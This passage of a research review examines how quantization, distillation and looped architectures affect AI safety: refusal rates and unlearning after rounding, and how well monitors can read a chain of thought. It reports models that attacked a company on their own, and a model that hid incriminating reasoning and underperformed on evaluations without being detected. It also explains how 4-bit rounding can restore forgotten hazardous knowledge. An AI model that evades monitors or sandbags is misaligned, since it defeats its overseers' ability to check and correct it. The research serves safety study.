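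Separating features inside the experts does not necessarily make a model easier to interpret. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and MoE language models with 19 layers on 10 billion tokens. Another language model then described what each coordinate of a layer's output responded to and tested the description on new passages. The descriptions scored 0.268 for the standard MoE and 0.375 for the dense model, so the MoE coordinates were harder to interpret. This doesn't contradict the toy result, because features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the coordinates.

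### Rounding away a safety edit

Unlearning and safety fine-tuning often change each weight only slightly, because developers want to keep the model's other abilities. Suppose an edit raises a weight from 0.21 to 0.23. Quantization to a grid with a step of 0.1 rounds both values to 0.2, so the 4-bit builds of the original and edited models store the same number. If this happened throughout the network, quantization would undo the safety work and leave the rest of the model intact.

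An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps about sixteen times smaller, say 0.00625. The two weights become 0.2125 and 0.23125, so nearly all of the edit remains.

Even on the coarse grid, though, some weights behave differently. The same edit moves a weight of 0.24 to 0.26, and these values round to 0.2 and 0.3. Here rounding makes the edit five times larger. If the weights are spread evenly across the grid, an edit of size δ crosses a rounding boundary with probability δ/s, where s is the step, and each crossing changes the stored weight by s. The average change is

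(δ/s) · s = δ

which is exactly the size of the edit. In the example, four-fifths of the changes disappear and one-fifth become five times as large. On this view, rounding adds noise to the edit without shrinking it, and the noise largely averages out because each activation is a sum over thousands of weights. Suppose the inputs to a sum over n weights are of equal size and the edit pushes every term the same way. The effect of the edit then exceeds the typical noise by a factor of

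√( n · δ / (s − δ) )

With 4,096 weights, this factor is 32. For an edit a hundred times smaller, it drops to about 3, and only about eight of the stored weights change. Real edits are less coordinated, so their factors will be lower.

On both views, therefore, a small edit leaves nearly all the stored weights unchanged. They differ on whether the few weights that do change are enough to preserve the edit's effect.

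Averaging works badly if the edit touches only a few weights, and it fails if one large weight stretches the quantization grid so far that its neighbours round to zero with or without the edit. The conversion tool may also introduce a bias. AWQ, for instance, uses sample text to choose which weights to protect. If the sample contains no harmful requests, AWQ may not protect weights that matter mainly for refusing them.

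Some researchers assume that quantization makes little difference to a model's outputs, but this assumption is most likely to fail for small safety edits. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists removing quantization among the changes that don't materially alter a model's outputs. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to define how deep a network is.

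Quantization-aware training prevents rounding from erasing the effects of safety training done at the same time. The model runs on rounded weights during training, so an edit that rounding would erase never appears to work. The problem returns if someone later rounds the weights more coarsely.

### Behaviour that comes from a teacher

Developers can search a model's training data to find out why it behaves badly, and filter the data to try to prevent a repeat. This may not be enough for a student model, because its data come from a teacher model and could carry the teacher's behaviour in patterns that no reader would notice in a single example. If the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities, a filter that checks only the text misses much of what it learns. A later section presents the experiments and a theorem on when training on a teacher's unrelated outputs moves a student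 towards the teacher.

Distillation can also fail to transfer a teacher's safe behaviour. A student trained only on the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems gets no examples of the teacher refusing a request. It may still refuse if it learned to before distillation, but the teacher's safety test results are then poor evidence about the student.

### Reasoning that stays out of the text

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers run automated monitors that read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and people can also use it to investigate after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford described reading the models'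 chains of thought as one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*) base part of the case for relying on a model's written reasoning on the structure of the transformer, the standard design for language models. While a model computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention can bring in information from earlier tokens, but it can't carry a later layer's result back to an earlier layer. That result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must pass through the text.

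The structure alone doesn't make the text readable. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to pretraining on human writing, which leads models to use words much as people do. They add that some harmful actions may take too little reasoning to leave a trace in the text. Models also write down much reasoning that they could have done silently, and they might do this less if, for example, a developer penalises long reasoning in training. Such a penalty would also save tokens, so it is another efficiency measure that could weaken monitoring.

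The number of layers is only a rough guide to how much reasoning a model can do between two tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and finds the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through anything people can read. It calls the length of this chain opaque serial depth. Operations that run in parallel add little to this depth. For example, summing 4,096 numbers takes only 12 steps, because a computer can add them repeatedly in pairs.

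By this measure, Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 has a depth of at most 4,490 consecutive hidden steps in the version with 1 billion weights and 11,662 in the version with 27 billion. The larger version has 27 times as many weights, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that MoE models are probably shallower than dense ones, which would be good for monitoring. Their software calculated a depth of 4,096 steps for an MoE design with 11 billion active weights and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 with 12 billion. But the MoE design had only 28 layers, and they measured it with 512 tokens of context and Gemma with its maximum context. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of routing, which doesn't itself shorten the path through a layer.

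Other designs would increase the depth. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps give a thousand times the depth of a single pass. A looped transformer is a milder change that runs some layers several times before each token, so the model still writes a chain of thought but can do more computation between tokens. Looped models are appealing because they can need less computing power. Kahn mentions studies in which they matched standard models with 50% to 90% less.

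Sheffield and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, use slightly different counting rules and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the width of the activation vectors and S the number of tokens in the context. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 5,160. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights but raises the depth only to 5,400. Running all 60 layers twice at the original width raises the depth to 10,320 without adding any weights.

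They found that depth has grown slowly among open models, and that no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000. Kimi K3 has unusually high depth per layer because it uses a recurrent component called a Gated DeltaNet, which they consider somewhat concerning. V4-Pro also measures as deep, but they attribute this to a flaw in their definition, which gives full weight to long sequences of trivial operations.

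The depth calculated for a model can depend heavily on which intermediate states count as readable. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several passes, carrying both draft tokens and vectors from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if people can't interpret those intermediate states, and 1.1 times if they can.

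OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case among the leading closed models of 2026. Shortly before its release in September, The Information reported that part of the network was looped. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models.

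Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and rates Astra as better aligned than Sol overall. The overview doesn't mention the architecture, so it doesn't show that looping caused the drop in monitorability.

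Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning writer, argues that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a bigger model would have the same effect. He thinks the plausible danger is that a looped model needs fewer written steps. He is right about the mechanism, but adding depth by looping takes far fewer resources than building a larger network. Shorter reasoning also seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra model. Its system card reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

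Several safety researchers told Kahn that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than that competitors might follow its precedent and loop their models further. The effects could also spread through distillation. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a shallow student might learn skills from a deep teacher that it would not have developed alone, such as hiding information in its chain of thought. They want companies to disclose their use of such teachers.

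### Predictions

If safety training misses some experts, rewording harmful requests should get past an MoE model's refusals more often than those of a dense model with similar training. Switching off a few well-chosen experts should also remove many of the MoE model's refusals, while switching off the same number at random should not. Neither should happen if refusal depends mostly on attention and shared experts. If the toy result about superposition carries over, probes should work at least as well on MoE models as on dense ones.

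Under the rounding-away argument, a 4-bit build of an edited model should move back towards the model before the edit. Unlearned knowledge should return while general ability holds up, as some unlearning experiments have found. Small edits should be the most affected, and 8-bit builds should lose very little of an edit. If rounding only adds noise, some refusals should disappear while others appear, and random noise of the same size should do similar damage. Rounding could still make a model unsafe in that case if many of its refusals were borderline.

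Researchers can test whether inspecting the training data is enough to rule out the transfer of a trait from teacher to student. They give a teacher model an unusual trait, filter every visible trace of it from the teacher's text and train a student on the rest. If the student acquires the trait anyway, inspection is not enough.

The cleanest test for monitoring would be to train models that differ only in the number of loops and give them equally difficult tasks. A monitor that reads the chain of thought should catch less misbehaviour as the number of loops increases, even when the models write equally long reasoning. Academic groups could try this with small models, but only OpenAI can do it with Astra.

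## Experiments comparing refusal before and after quantization

Developers usually evaluate a chat model at full precision and apply the result to its compressed copies. Ferrara (2026) observes in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that people rarely recheck those copies. To do so, researchers send the same harmful requests to the original model and to a quantized build, label each reply as complying or refusing, and compare the labels.

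Suppose that, out of n requests, only the build complies with u of them and only the original complies with v. Two quantities then matter:

shift = (u − v) / n

churn = (u + v) / n

The shift is the change in the compliance rate after quantization, and the churn is the share of requests on which the original and quantized models disagree. If 10 requests in 100 change from refusal to compliance and another 10 change from compliance to refusal, the churn is 20% and the shift is zero. Studies that report only the shift can therefore seem to contradict studies that report only the churn.

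### Broad audits

An early audit by Hong and colleagues (2024) found that quantization was generally safer than pruning (deleting weights) and that Llama 2 models at 4 bits or more kept or even improved their fairness, according to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026). *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites the same audit for the claim that compression can either weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

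Later audits covered more builds but found no simpler pattern. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants, using a language model as the judge and checking its judgments against human labels. According to Kaya's summary, no quantization method was consistently the safest.

Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues also found that quantization-aware training damaged safety more than rounding a finished model. This seems to conflict with the theoretical argument that such training protects refusal, but the training data matter. Training a model to adapt to rounding on ordinary helpful text doesn't train it to refuse, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety. The makers of gpt-oss and Kimi K3 combined quantization-aware training with post-training, so the result may not apply to their models.

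Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger changes. The study covers 45 quantized builds of six models with up to about 7 billion weights each. Of these builds, 34 are in GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp, and the rest were made with AWQ or GPTQ, a similar 4-bit method. The refusal rate, as labelled by a language model, moved by up to 56.8 points in the AWQ builds and 51.4 in the GPTQ builds. It moved by at most 2.7 points in the six builds that used Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format.

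The same study tested whether ordinary quality scores can replace a safety test. It compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. In nine builds, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Seven of these used AWQ or GPTQ. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ build of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while BERTScore, which measures how closely answers resemble reference answers, rose by 8.5.

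Some of these numbers probably overstate the damage. The 68-point fall comes from the study's direct refusal measure, which seems to match typical refusal phrases. Phrase matching and the judge disagreed by as much as 65 points on one build. The affected builds also opened their refusals in more varied ways, which a phrase matcher can miss. However, when Kadadekar had a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel a sample of 11,470 replies, none of the nine builds changed category.

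The software is another possible cause. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in others. If those programs format prompts differently, the model receives different input, and part of the apparent effect of quantization comes from formatting.

Two quantization methods can also shift the same model's compliance rate in opposite directions. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should refuse. The original model complied with 14.7% of them, a 4-bit version made by plain rounding complied with 19.0%, and an AWQ version complied with 11.0%. The rise of 4.3 points is only 13 requests, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples, so it could easily be due to chance.

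### Why some answers change and others don't

A model that always picks the most probable next token refuses when the opening of a refusal is more probable than the opening of a compliant reply. The margin, m, is the log-probability of the refusal opening minus that of the compliant opening, so it is positive when the model refuses. Quantization switches the model between refusing and complying if it changes the sign of m.

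Wu and colleagues (2026) measured margins in sixteen language models. Their result, as *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) states it, is that the margin after quantization is roughly

m′ ≈ c·m + b

with c usually below 1, so margins shrink. Shrinking alone can't change an answer, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.9 is still positive. The constant b can. With c = 0.9 and b = −0.45, every refusal with a margin below 0.5 turns into compliance, and no compliance turns into refusal. All the churn then goes in one direction and adds up to a shift.

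Random noise has a different effect. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), which mostly studies models that score other models' replies, uses the formula

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the typical size of the disturbance. A decision with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, one with 2σ about 2% and one with 3σ about 0.1%. Since noise pushes both ways, it can produce a lot of churn and hardly any shift. In one test, 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of the decisions Qwen2.5-7B made as a judge. Of these changes, 94 went one way and 96 the other, so its accuracy moved by only 0.07 points.

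Neither formula is exact. The noise formula predicted that a 3-billion-weight judge would change 23.6% of its decisions, but it changed 37.6%. *Sirius-Tiamat* tried the linear fit on a small classifier and found a downward shift with growing noise rather than shrinkage. In all this work, though, answers changed mainly where the original model was nearly undecided.

The choice of test prompts therefore affects an audit's result. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that refusal survived in its models, while biased answers to open-ended questions became more common at lower precision. It attributes the surviving refusals to safety training, which directly rewards refusing overtly harmful requests and so leaves a wide margin. Responses to disguised or borderline requests should have narrower margins and change more. This account does not easily explain Kadadekar's results, because refusal of overtly harmful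 requests collapsed in some of that study's builds. A model with 1 billion weights may never have had wide margins.

### Scoring the replies

When quantization damages a model so badly that it produces nonsense, researchers have to decide how to score the replies. Al Hakim and colleagues applied SmoothQuant, a method that rounds activations as well as weights, to Gemma 7B. The quantized model gave only invalid or irrelevant replies, yet the automated classifiers counted 100% of them as harmful on two English benchmarks. The researchers noticed the failure and excluded this version from their later analysis.

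*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) left the weights alone and rounded the model's stored memory of the conversation, which damaged refusal severely in some models and hardly at all in others. Two people who checked a sample of its labels were told to use the opposite rule and count garbled replies as refusals, which would have made the broken Gemma build look perfectly safe.

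The same problem affects a result from Agnihotri and colleagues. The 4-bit build of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, complied with 77.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 56.7% for the original. But 42% of the build's replies were so repetitive that the researchers classed them as incoherent. If those replies counted as refusals, compliance could be no higher than 58%, which would erase nearly all of the 21-point rise.

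Sampling settings also affect whether a model refuses. Chat services usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a "temperature" setting controls how random the choice is. *Q-resafe* (2025), another audit that tried many such settings, gives an example in which a modest change of temperature turned a refusal into compliance without any quantization. Two audits of the same build can therefore disagree because they used different sampling settings.

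### A controlled comparison of three small models

Kaya's study from November 2026 deals with most of these problems. It compares builds of three dense chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, using the same prompts, software and greedy decoding (always picking the most probable token) for each build. The main 4-bit build uses plain rounding at 4.5 bits per weight. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them, though in a private repository rather than a public registry.

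The study has two settings. In the free start, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get past refusal) and wrote the whole reply itself. In the forced start, each model received 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and could continue complying or refuse. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so any weakening of refusal should be easiest to see in the forced start.

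A language model classified each reply by whether it complied with the request. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 800 replies by hand without knowing which build had produced them.

### Labels that change at 8 bits

An 8-bit build, which gives harmless text almost exactly the same likelihood as the original does, served as a control, so its safety behaviour should be the same. Running the original weights twice produced identical text every time, which rules out the software as a source of differences.

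Most forced-start replies still changed after 8-bit quantization. Only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, 35% of Llama's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the originals token for token. The judge's label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of requests, respectively. Compliance rates changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, differences that could all be due to chance.

Greedy decoding explains how many labels can change while the overall rate barely moves. If one next token has a probability of 50.1% and another 49.9%, a tiny error in the weights can swap their order. Every later token depends on that choice, so a reply that would have ended in refusal may now comply, or the reverse. Requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance cross it in both directions about equally often. For Qwen2.5-3B, 9.6% of 562 requests changed labels, which is 54 requests. Given the net shift of +0.7 points, about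 29 of these must have moved towards harm and 25 away from it.

At 4 bits, churn in the forced start roughly doubled, to 18.0%, 18.5% and 8.0%. Even these rates are not far from the variation in ordinary use. When Kaya sampled twice from the same original weights, the labels differed for 15.1% of requests in Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% in Llama.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. Much of this switching could also come from near ties, where a small numerical change is enough to change the answer, which would make it less alarming. However, they also found far more switching at 4 bits than at higher precision.

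Churn still matters to a developer who has tested particular prompts. If engineers train a model until it refuses all 50 jailbreaks they have found, a quantized build may answer a few of them again even though its overall refusal rate is unchanged.

### The paired test for Llama

With a free start, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 180 of the 400 jailbreak prompts, or 45.0%. Its 4-bit build complied with 139, or 34.8%. The two copies got the same label on 333 prompts. Of the other 67, the build newly refused 54 and newly complied with 13:

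shift = (13 − 54) / 400 = −10.25 points

churn = (13 + 54) / 400 = 16.75%

If quantization were as likely to turn a refusal into an answer as the reverse, the 67 changes would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 13 about once in two million tries. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give about 3 in 1,000, because that comparison ignores how similarly the two copies behave on most prompts.

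Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for planning such tests. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest shift a paired test can reliably find is at most about

2.8 · √(churn / n)

With as much churn as in Llama's test, 400 prompts are enough to detect a shift of 5.7 points. With 100 prompts, the shift would have to be 11.5 points, so an audit of that size could easily miss a change as large as Llama's. Detecting a shift of 3 points takes nearly 1,500 prompts. The true shift may therefore be the same in small audits that find no effect and in those that find a moderate one.

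The drop in Llama's compliance doesn't seem to be an accident of one test. It first appeared in 200 development prompts, and Kaya then predicted its direction before running the 400 new ones. Compliance fell by only 1.3 points in the 8-bit build. The drop was 7.2 points when measured with Llama Guard, a separate classifier that judges whether a reply is unsafe. However, no humans labeled replies for this setting, and all the replies came from greedy decoding. A deployed copy that samples its replies might show a smaller or larger difference.

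The 4-bit Llama is not clearly safer than the original. Both models refused ordinary harmless requests about equally often, but the 4-bit version refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original. It appears to have become more sensitive to jailbreak-style wording rather than better at recognising harm. This comparison was exploratory and used only 210 prompts.

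### The two Qwen models

Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in the forced start. According to the judge, it continued into harmful content for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, an increase of 6.2 points. Based on Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

That interval is wide because Kaya labelled only 25 of the 393 pairs of replies that the judge considered harmless on both sides. Each of those 25 represents almost 16 requests, so changing one label moves the estimate by 2.8 points. Kaya also labelled every pair on which the judge had found a difference, and these pairs contribute a shift of only 4.4 points (the 4-bit build alone gave a harmful reply in 34 of them, and the original alone in 9).

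The larger estimate may still be closer to the truth. The judge missed many replies that a person considered harmful, often because the 128-token limit cut them off just as the model began to comply. The direction of the effect is reliable, since the judge, Llama Guard and the human labels all show the same one.

When Qwen2.5-3B wrote its own opening, it showed no significant shift on jailbreak prompts after quantization. Its compliance with plain harmful requests rose slightly, from 1.6% to 4.3%, so the quantized build answered well over twice as many of them as the original. Of the requests whose outcome changed, 17 moved towards harm and 2 away from it, and the result held up after correction for multiple tests.

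Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either main setting. In the free start, its compliance rose by 10.0 points on the development prompts but only 3.8 on the held-out ones, and the held-out rise was not significant after correction. The effect may still be real but too small to detect with 400 prompts. Compliance on SORRY-Bench also rose by 3.8 points, close to the 4.3 that Agnihotri and colleagues found with a different version of Qwen3-4B and a different quantizer.

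### Artificial errors of the same size

A 4-bit build differs from its original by a particular set of rounding errors. Llama's build might refuse more because any errors of that size increase its refusals, or because these particular errors happen to. To find out which, Kaya made 16-bit copies of the models with artificial errors.

Kaya tested altered copies in the two cases where a shift had appeared. One copy had the sign of every rounding error reversed. Three had the errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, and three had them replaced with random noise of the same size. Others had the real errors scaled to half or twice their size.

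| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Errors with reversed sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors at half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Errors at twice size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

*Shift in compliance or harmful continuation, in percentage points.*

On average, the six shuffled and random copies did not move the same way as the real build, as they would have if any disturbance made Llama cautious. Reversing the errors also reversed the estimated shift in both models, although neither reversed result is significant on its own.

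A simple approximation fits these results. Let E_i be the error in weight i and g_i the effect on compliance of a small increase in that weight. Then

shift ≈ Σ g_i · E_i

Reversing the sign of every E_i reverses the sign of the sum, doubling every E_i doubles the sum, and random errors give sums that average to zero. The number of bits mostly determines the size of the errors but not their alignment with g, so two builds with the same bit width can behave differently.

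The approximation also implies that a single set of random errors can produce a sizeable shift. In Llama, the shifts in the six copies with random errors ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. The real build's −10.3 lies about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so it would not be very surprising as a seventh random draw. Qwen2.5-3B's shift is more unusual, at about 2.8 standard deviations. Kaya calls both shifts specific to the rounding error, which is right in the sense that the pattern of the errors determines the direction. Six copies are too few to tell whether quantizers produce errors with unusually large effects or whether each build's shift is a matter of chance.

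Llama refused more after quantization, so the results don't support the idea that quantization simply weakens safety training, which would make models refuse less. They also don't fit the idea that rounding is harmless noise, because the changes in a particular build need not cancel out.

### Bit width is a poor guide

Other quantizers gave different results for the same two models.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
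|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 4-bit rounding | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

MXFP4 uses the fewest bits and worsened ordinary text prediction the most in both models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour unchanged. For Llama, it produced the largest shift in the table. Plain rounding in smaller groups shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.1 points, while Q4_K_M shifted it by −1.2, although both use 5.0 bits per weight.

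Ordinary measures of text quality don't help much either. The Llama copy with half-size errors made each token of the original's harmless replies only about 0.5% less likely, which a routine check would probably miss, yet its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. This agrees with Kadadekar's finding from different models and measures, and together they are good evidence that a quality check can't replace a safety test.

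Q4_K_M did well in both studies, so it is a sensible default for someone who can't run a test. But the evidence covers only eight builds of small models, and Kadadekar's wider safety checks still rejected one of that study's six builds. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and, at 4 bits, testing each build against its original model.

### Other languages

Most of these audits used English prompts. Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models with 7–8 billion weights in English, Korean and Arabic. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B with GPTQ lowered its share of safe replies to harmful requests from 83.3% to 78.7% in English, from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic, and from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean. For Qwen2.5-7B, GPTQ left the English share almost unchanged but lowered it by 6.8 percentage points in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic.

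The judge counted nonsensical or unrelated answers separately, so a fall in safe replies does not always mean a rise in harmful ones. The Llama build may have been damaged more generally, since its accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test fell from 76.5% to 34.7%. The Qwen build, however, lost only 2.3 points on that test. Its weaker results in Korean and Arabic suggest that an audit in English can miss damage. The 8-bit methods changed results much less in every language, and the largest drop outside the broken Gemma build was 5.4 points.

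### Honesty, bias and agents

There is little evidence on honesty, and the results vary with the kind of test. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied with 42.7% of requests to deceive at full precision and 53.7% at 4 bits. With 300 prompts, the 11-point rise is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. The 4-bit model's score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, barely changed. The deception test measures willingness to deceive on request, which is closely related to refusal, and doesn't show whether a quantized model is more likely to lie to its own user.

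Bias can change independently of refusal. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that quantization can reduce toxic language while slightly increasing stereotypes and unfairness in generated text, especially at very low precision.

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports that quantizing agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, mostly increased how often they made mistakes the original already made. Only 0.18% of the failures were new kinds. One model broke the rules for calling tools in 0.38% of cases at full precision, and quantization raised that rate by only 0.09 percentage points. The margin account predicts this pattern, because a small disturbance usually shifts a model to the option it had ranked second. If harmful actions follow the same pattern, thorough testing of the original would show which ones to look for in the quantized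 version. But the study measured errors in using tools and didn't test whether quantized agents take harmful actions more often.

### Larger models

The most detailed refusal comparisons, by Kadadekar, Kaya, Agnihotri and colleagues, and Al Hakim and colleagues, all use dense models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, like those many people run on their own computers. Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more stable under quantization. Kharinaev and colleagues found that larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods, but Hua and colleagues found that they had no consistent advantage on bias.

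None of the four includes a large MoE model. Routing could make the effects of quantization less predictable, since a small error can change which experts process a token. But this effect may be small, because developers often keep the router at higher precision. Kimi K3 has no higher-precision original, but researchers could still compare its 4-bit weights with the lower-precision versions that third parties make.

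## Whether unlearning, probes and safety repairs survive quantization

A quantized model can refuse as often as the original and still lose other safety protections. Developers also train models to forget dangerous or copyrighted material, monitor activations for warning signs, and patch models that have become less safe. These measures all depend on weights or activations, which quantization changes.

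### Forgotten material returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried to make language models forget BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, two sets of text from the MUSE benchmark. They used two basic methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to assign the text lower probability, and negative preference optimization (NPO) trains it to treat the text as answers to avoid. Both can ruin a model's other abilities, so researchers usually add a constraint. They either keep training the model on related text it should remember, or penalise it for moving away from its original probabilities on that text (a KL penalty). Zhang and colleagues tested each method alone and with each constraint, making six combinations.

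On average, the unlearning methods with a constraint left 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after plain 4-bit rounding. The 83% is an average, though some later papers quote it as a maximum.

The results for the novels show which methods failed most. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how many words the model's output shares with the correct text when it continues a passage or answers questions about the books.

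| Model | Recitation, 16-bit | Recitation, 4-bit | Questions, 16-bit | Questions, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 0.0 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 33.7 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
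| NPO, training on kept text | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 34.2 |

Gradient ascent with a KL penalty did worst. At 4 bits, the unlearned model reproduced the material it was meant to forget 89% as well as the original model did at 4 bits. Gradient ascent alone seems to withstand quantization only because it destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the material it was meant to keep.

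A model that never saw the novels still scores 24.1 on the questions at 4 bits, so that score is the baseline for measuring recovery. The four constrained methods recovered between 61% and 83% of the gap between this baseline and the 4-bit original, so the conclusion holds.

Rounding to 4 bits also repaired damage from unlearning. On the news articles, gradient ascent with training on kept text had lowered the score on kept material to 34.2. The 4-bit copy of the unlearned model scored 47.7, almost the same as the 48.2 scored by the 4-bit copy of the original model. This supports the argument that rounding erases the unlearning edit, since random noise would hardly improve a model this much. AWQ and GPTQ gave about the same results as plain rounding, while 8-bit copies stayed close to the unlearned model.

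*QUAIL* (2026) found the same failure and reported that more than 99.9% of weights round to the same value before and after unlearning. On average, at most about four weights in a sum over 4,096 would therefore change. Zhang and colleagues blame the low learning rates used in unlearning, typically 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama 3 8B.

### How general the recovery is

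*DurableUn* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Rounding to 8 bits restored none of the forgotten answers, but rounding to 4 bits restored answers in every model where unlearning had really worked, and barely changed accuracy on other questions. The method that removed answers most thoroughly was also the most fragile. Its accuracy on the forgotten questions was 0.8% at full precision, and its recovery score at 4 bits was 18.9 times as large, which is still only about 15%. The main results come from a single random seed.

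Recovery was smaller in a test closer to safety researchers' concerns. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) applied six methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to remove knowledge covered by WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Rounding to NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, restored six to seven percentage points of accuracy after every gradient-based method. Guessing scores 25% on this test, so there is less room for recovery than in tests of recitation.

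Sometimes rounding instead destroys what is left. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) converted 150 unlearned models to NF4 and scored them on 20 measures. Many models' scores fell on some common measures, including word overlap with the forgotten answers. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that also process images, therefore counts a rise in forgotten answers as recovery only if results on matched control questions haven't changed to a similar degree. This rule could miss real cases like Zhang and colleagues' news experiment, where rounding restored both the forgotten and the kept material because unlearning had damaged both.

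### Unlearning that withstands rounding

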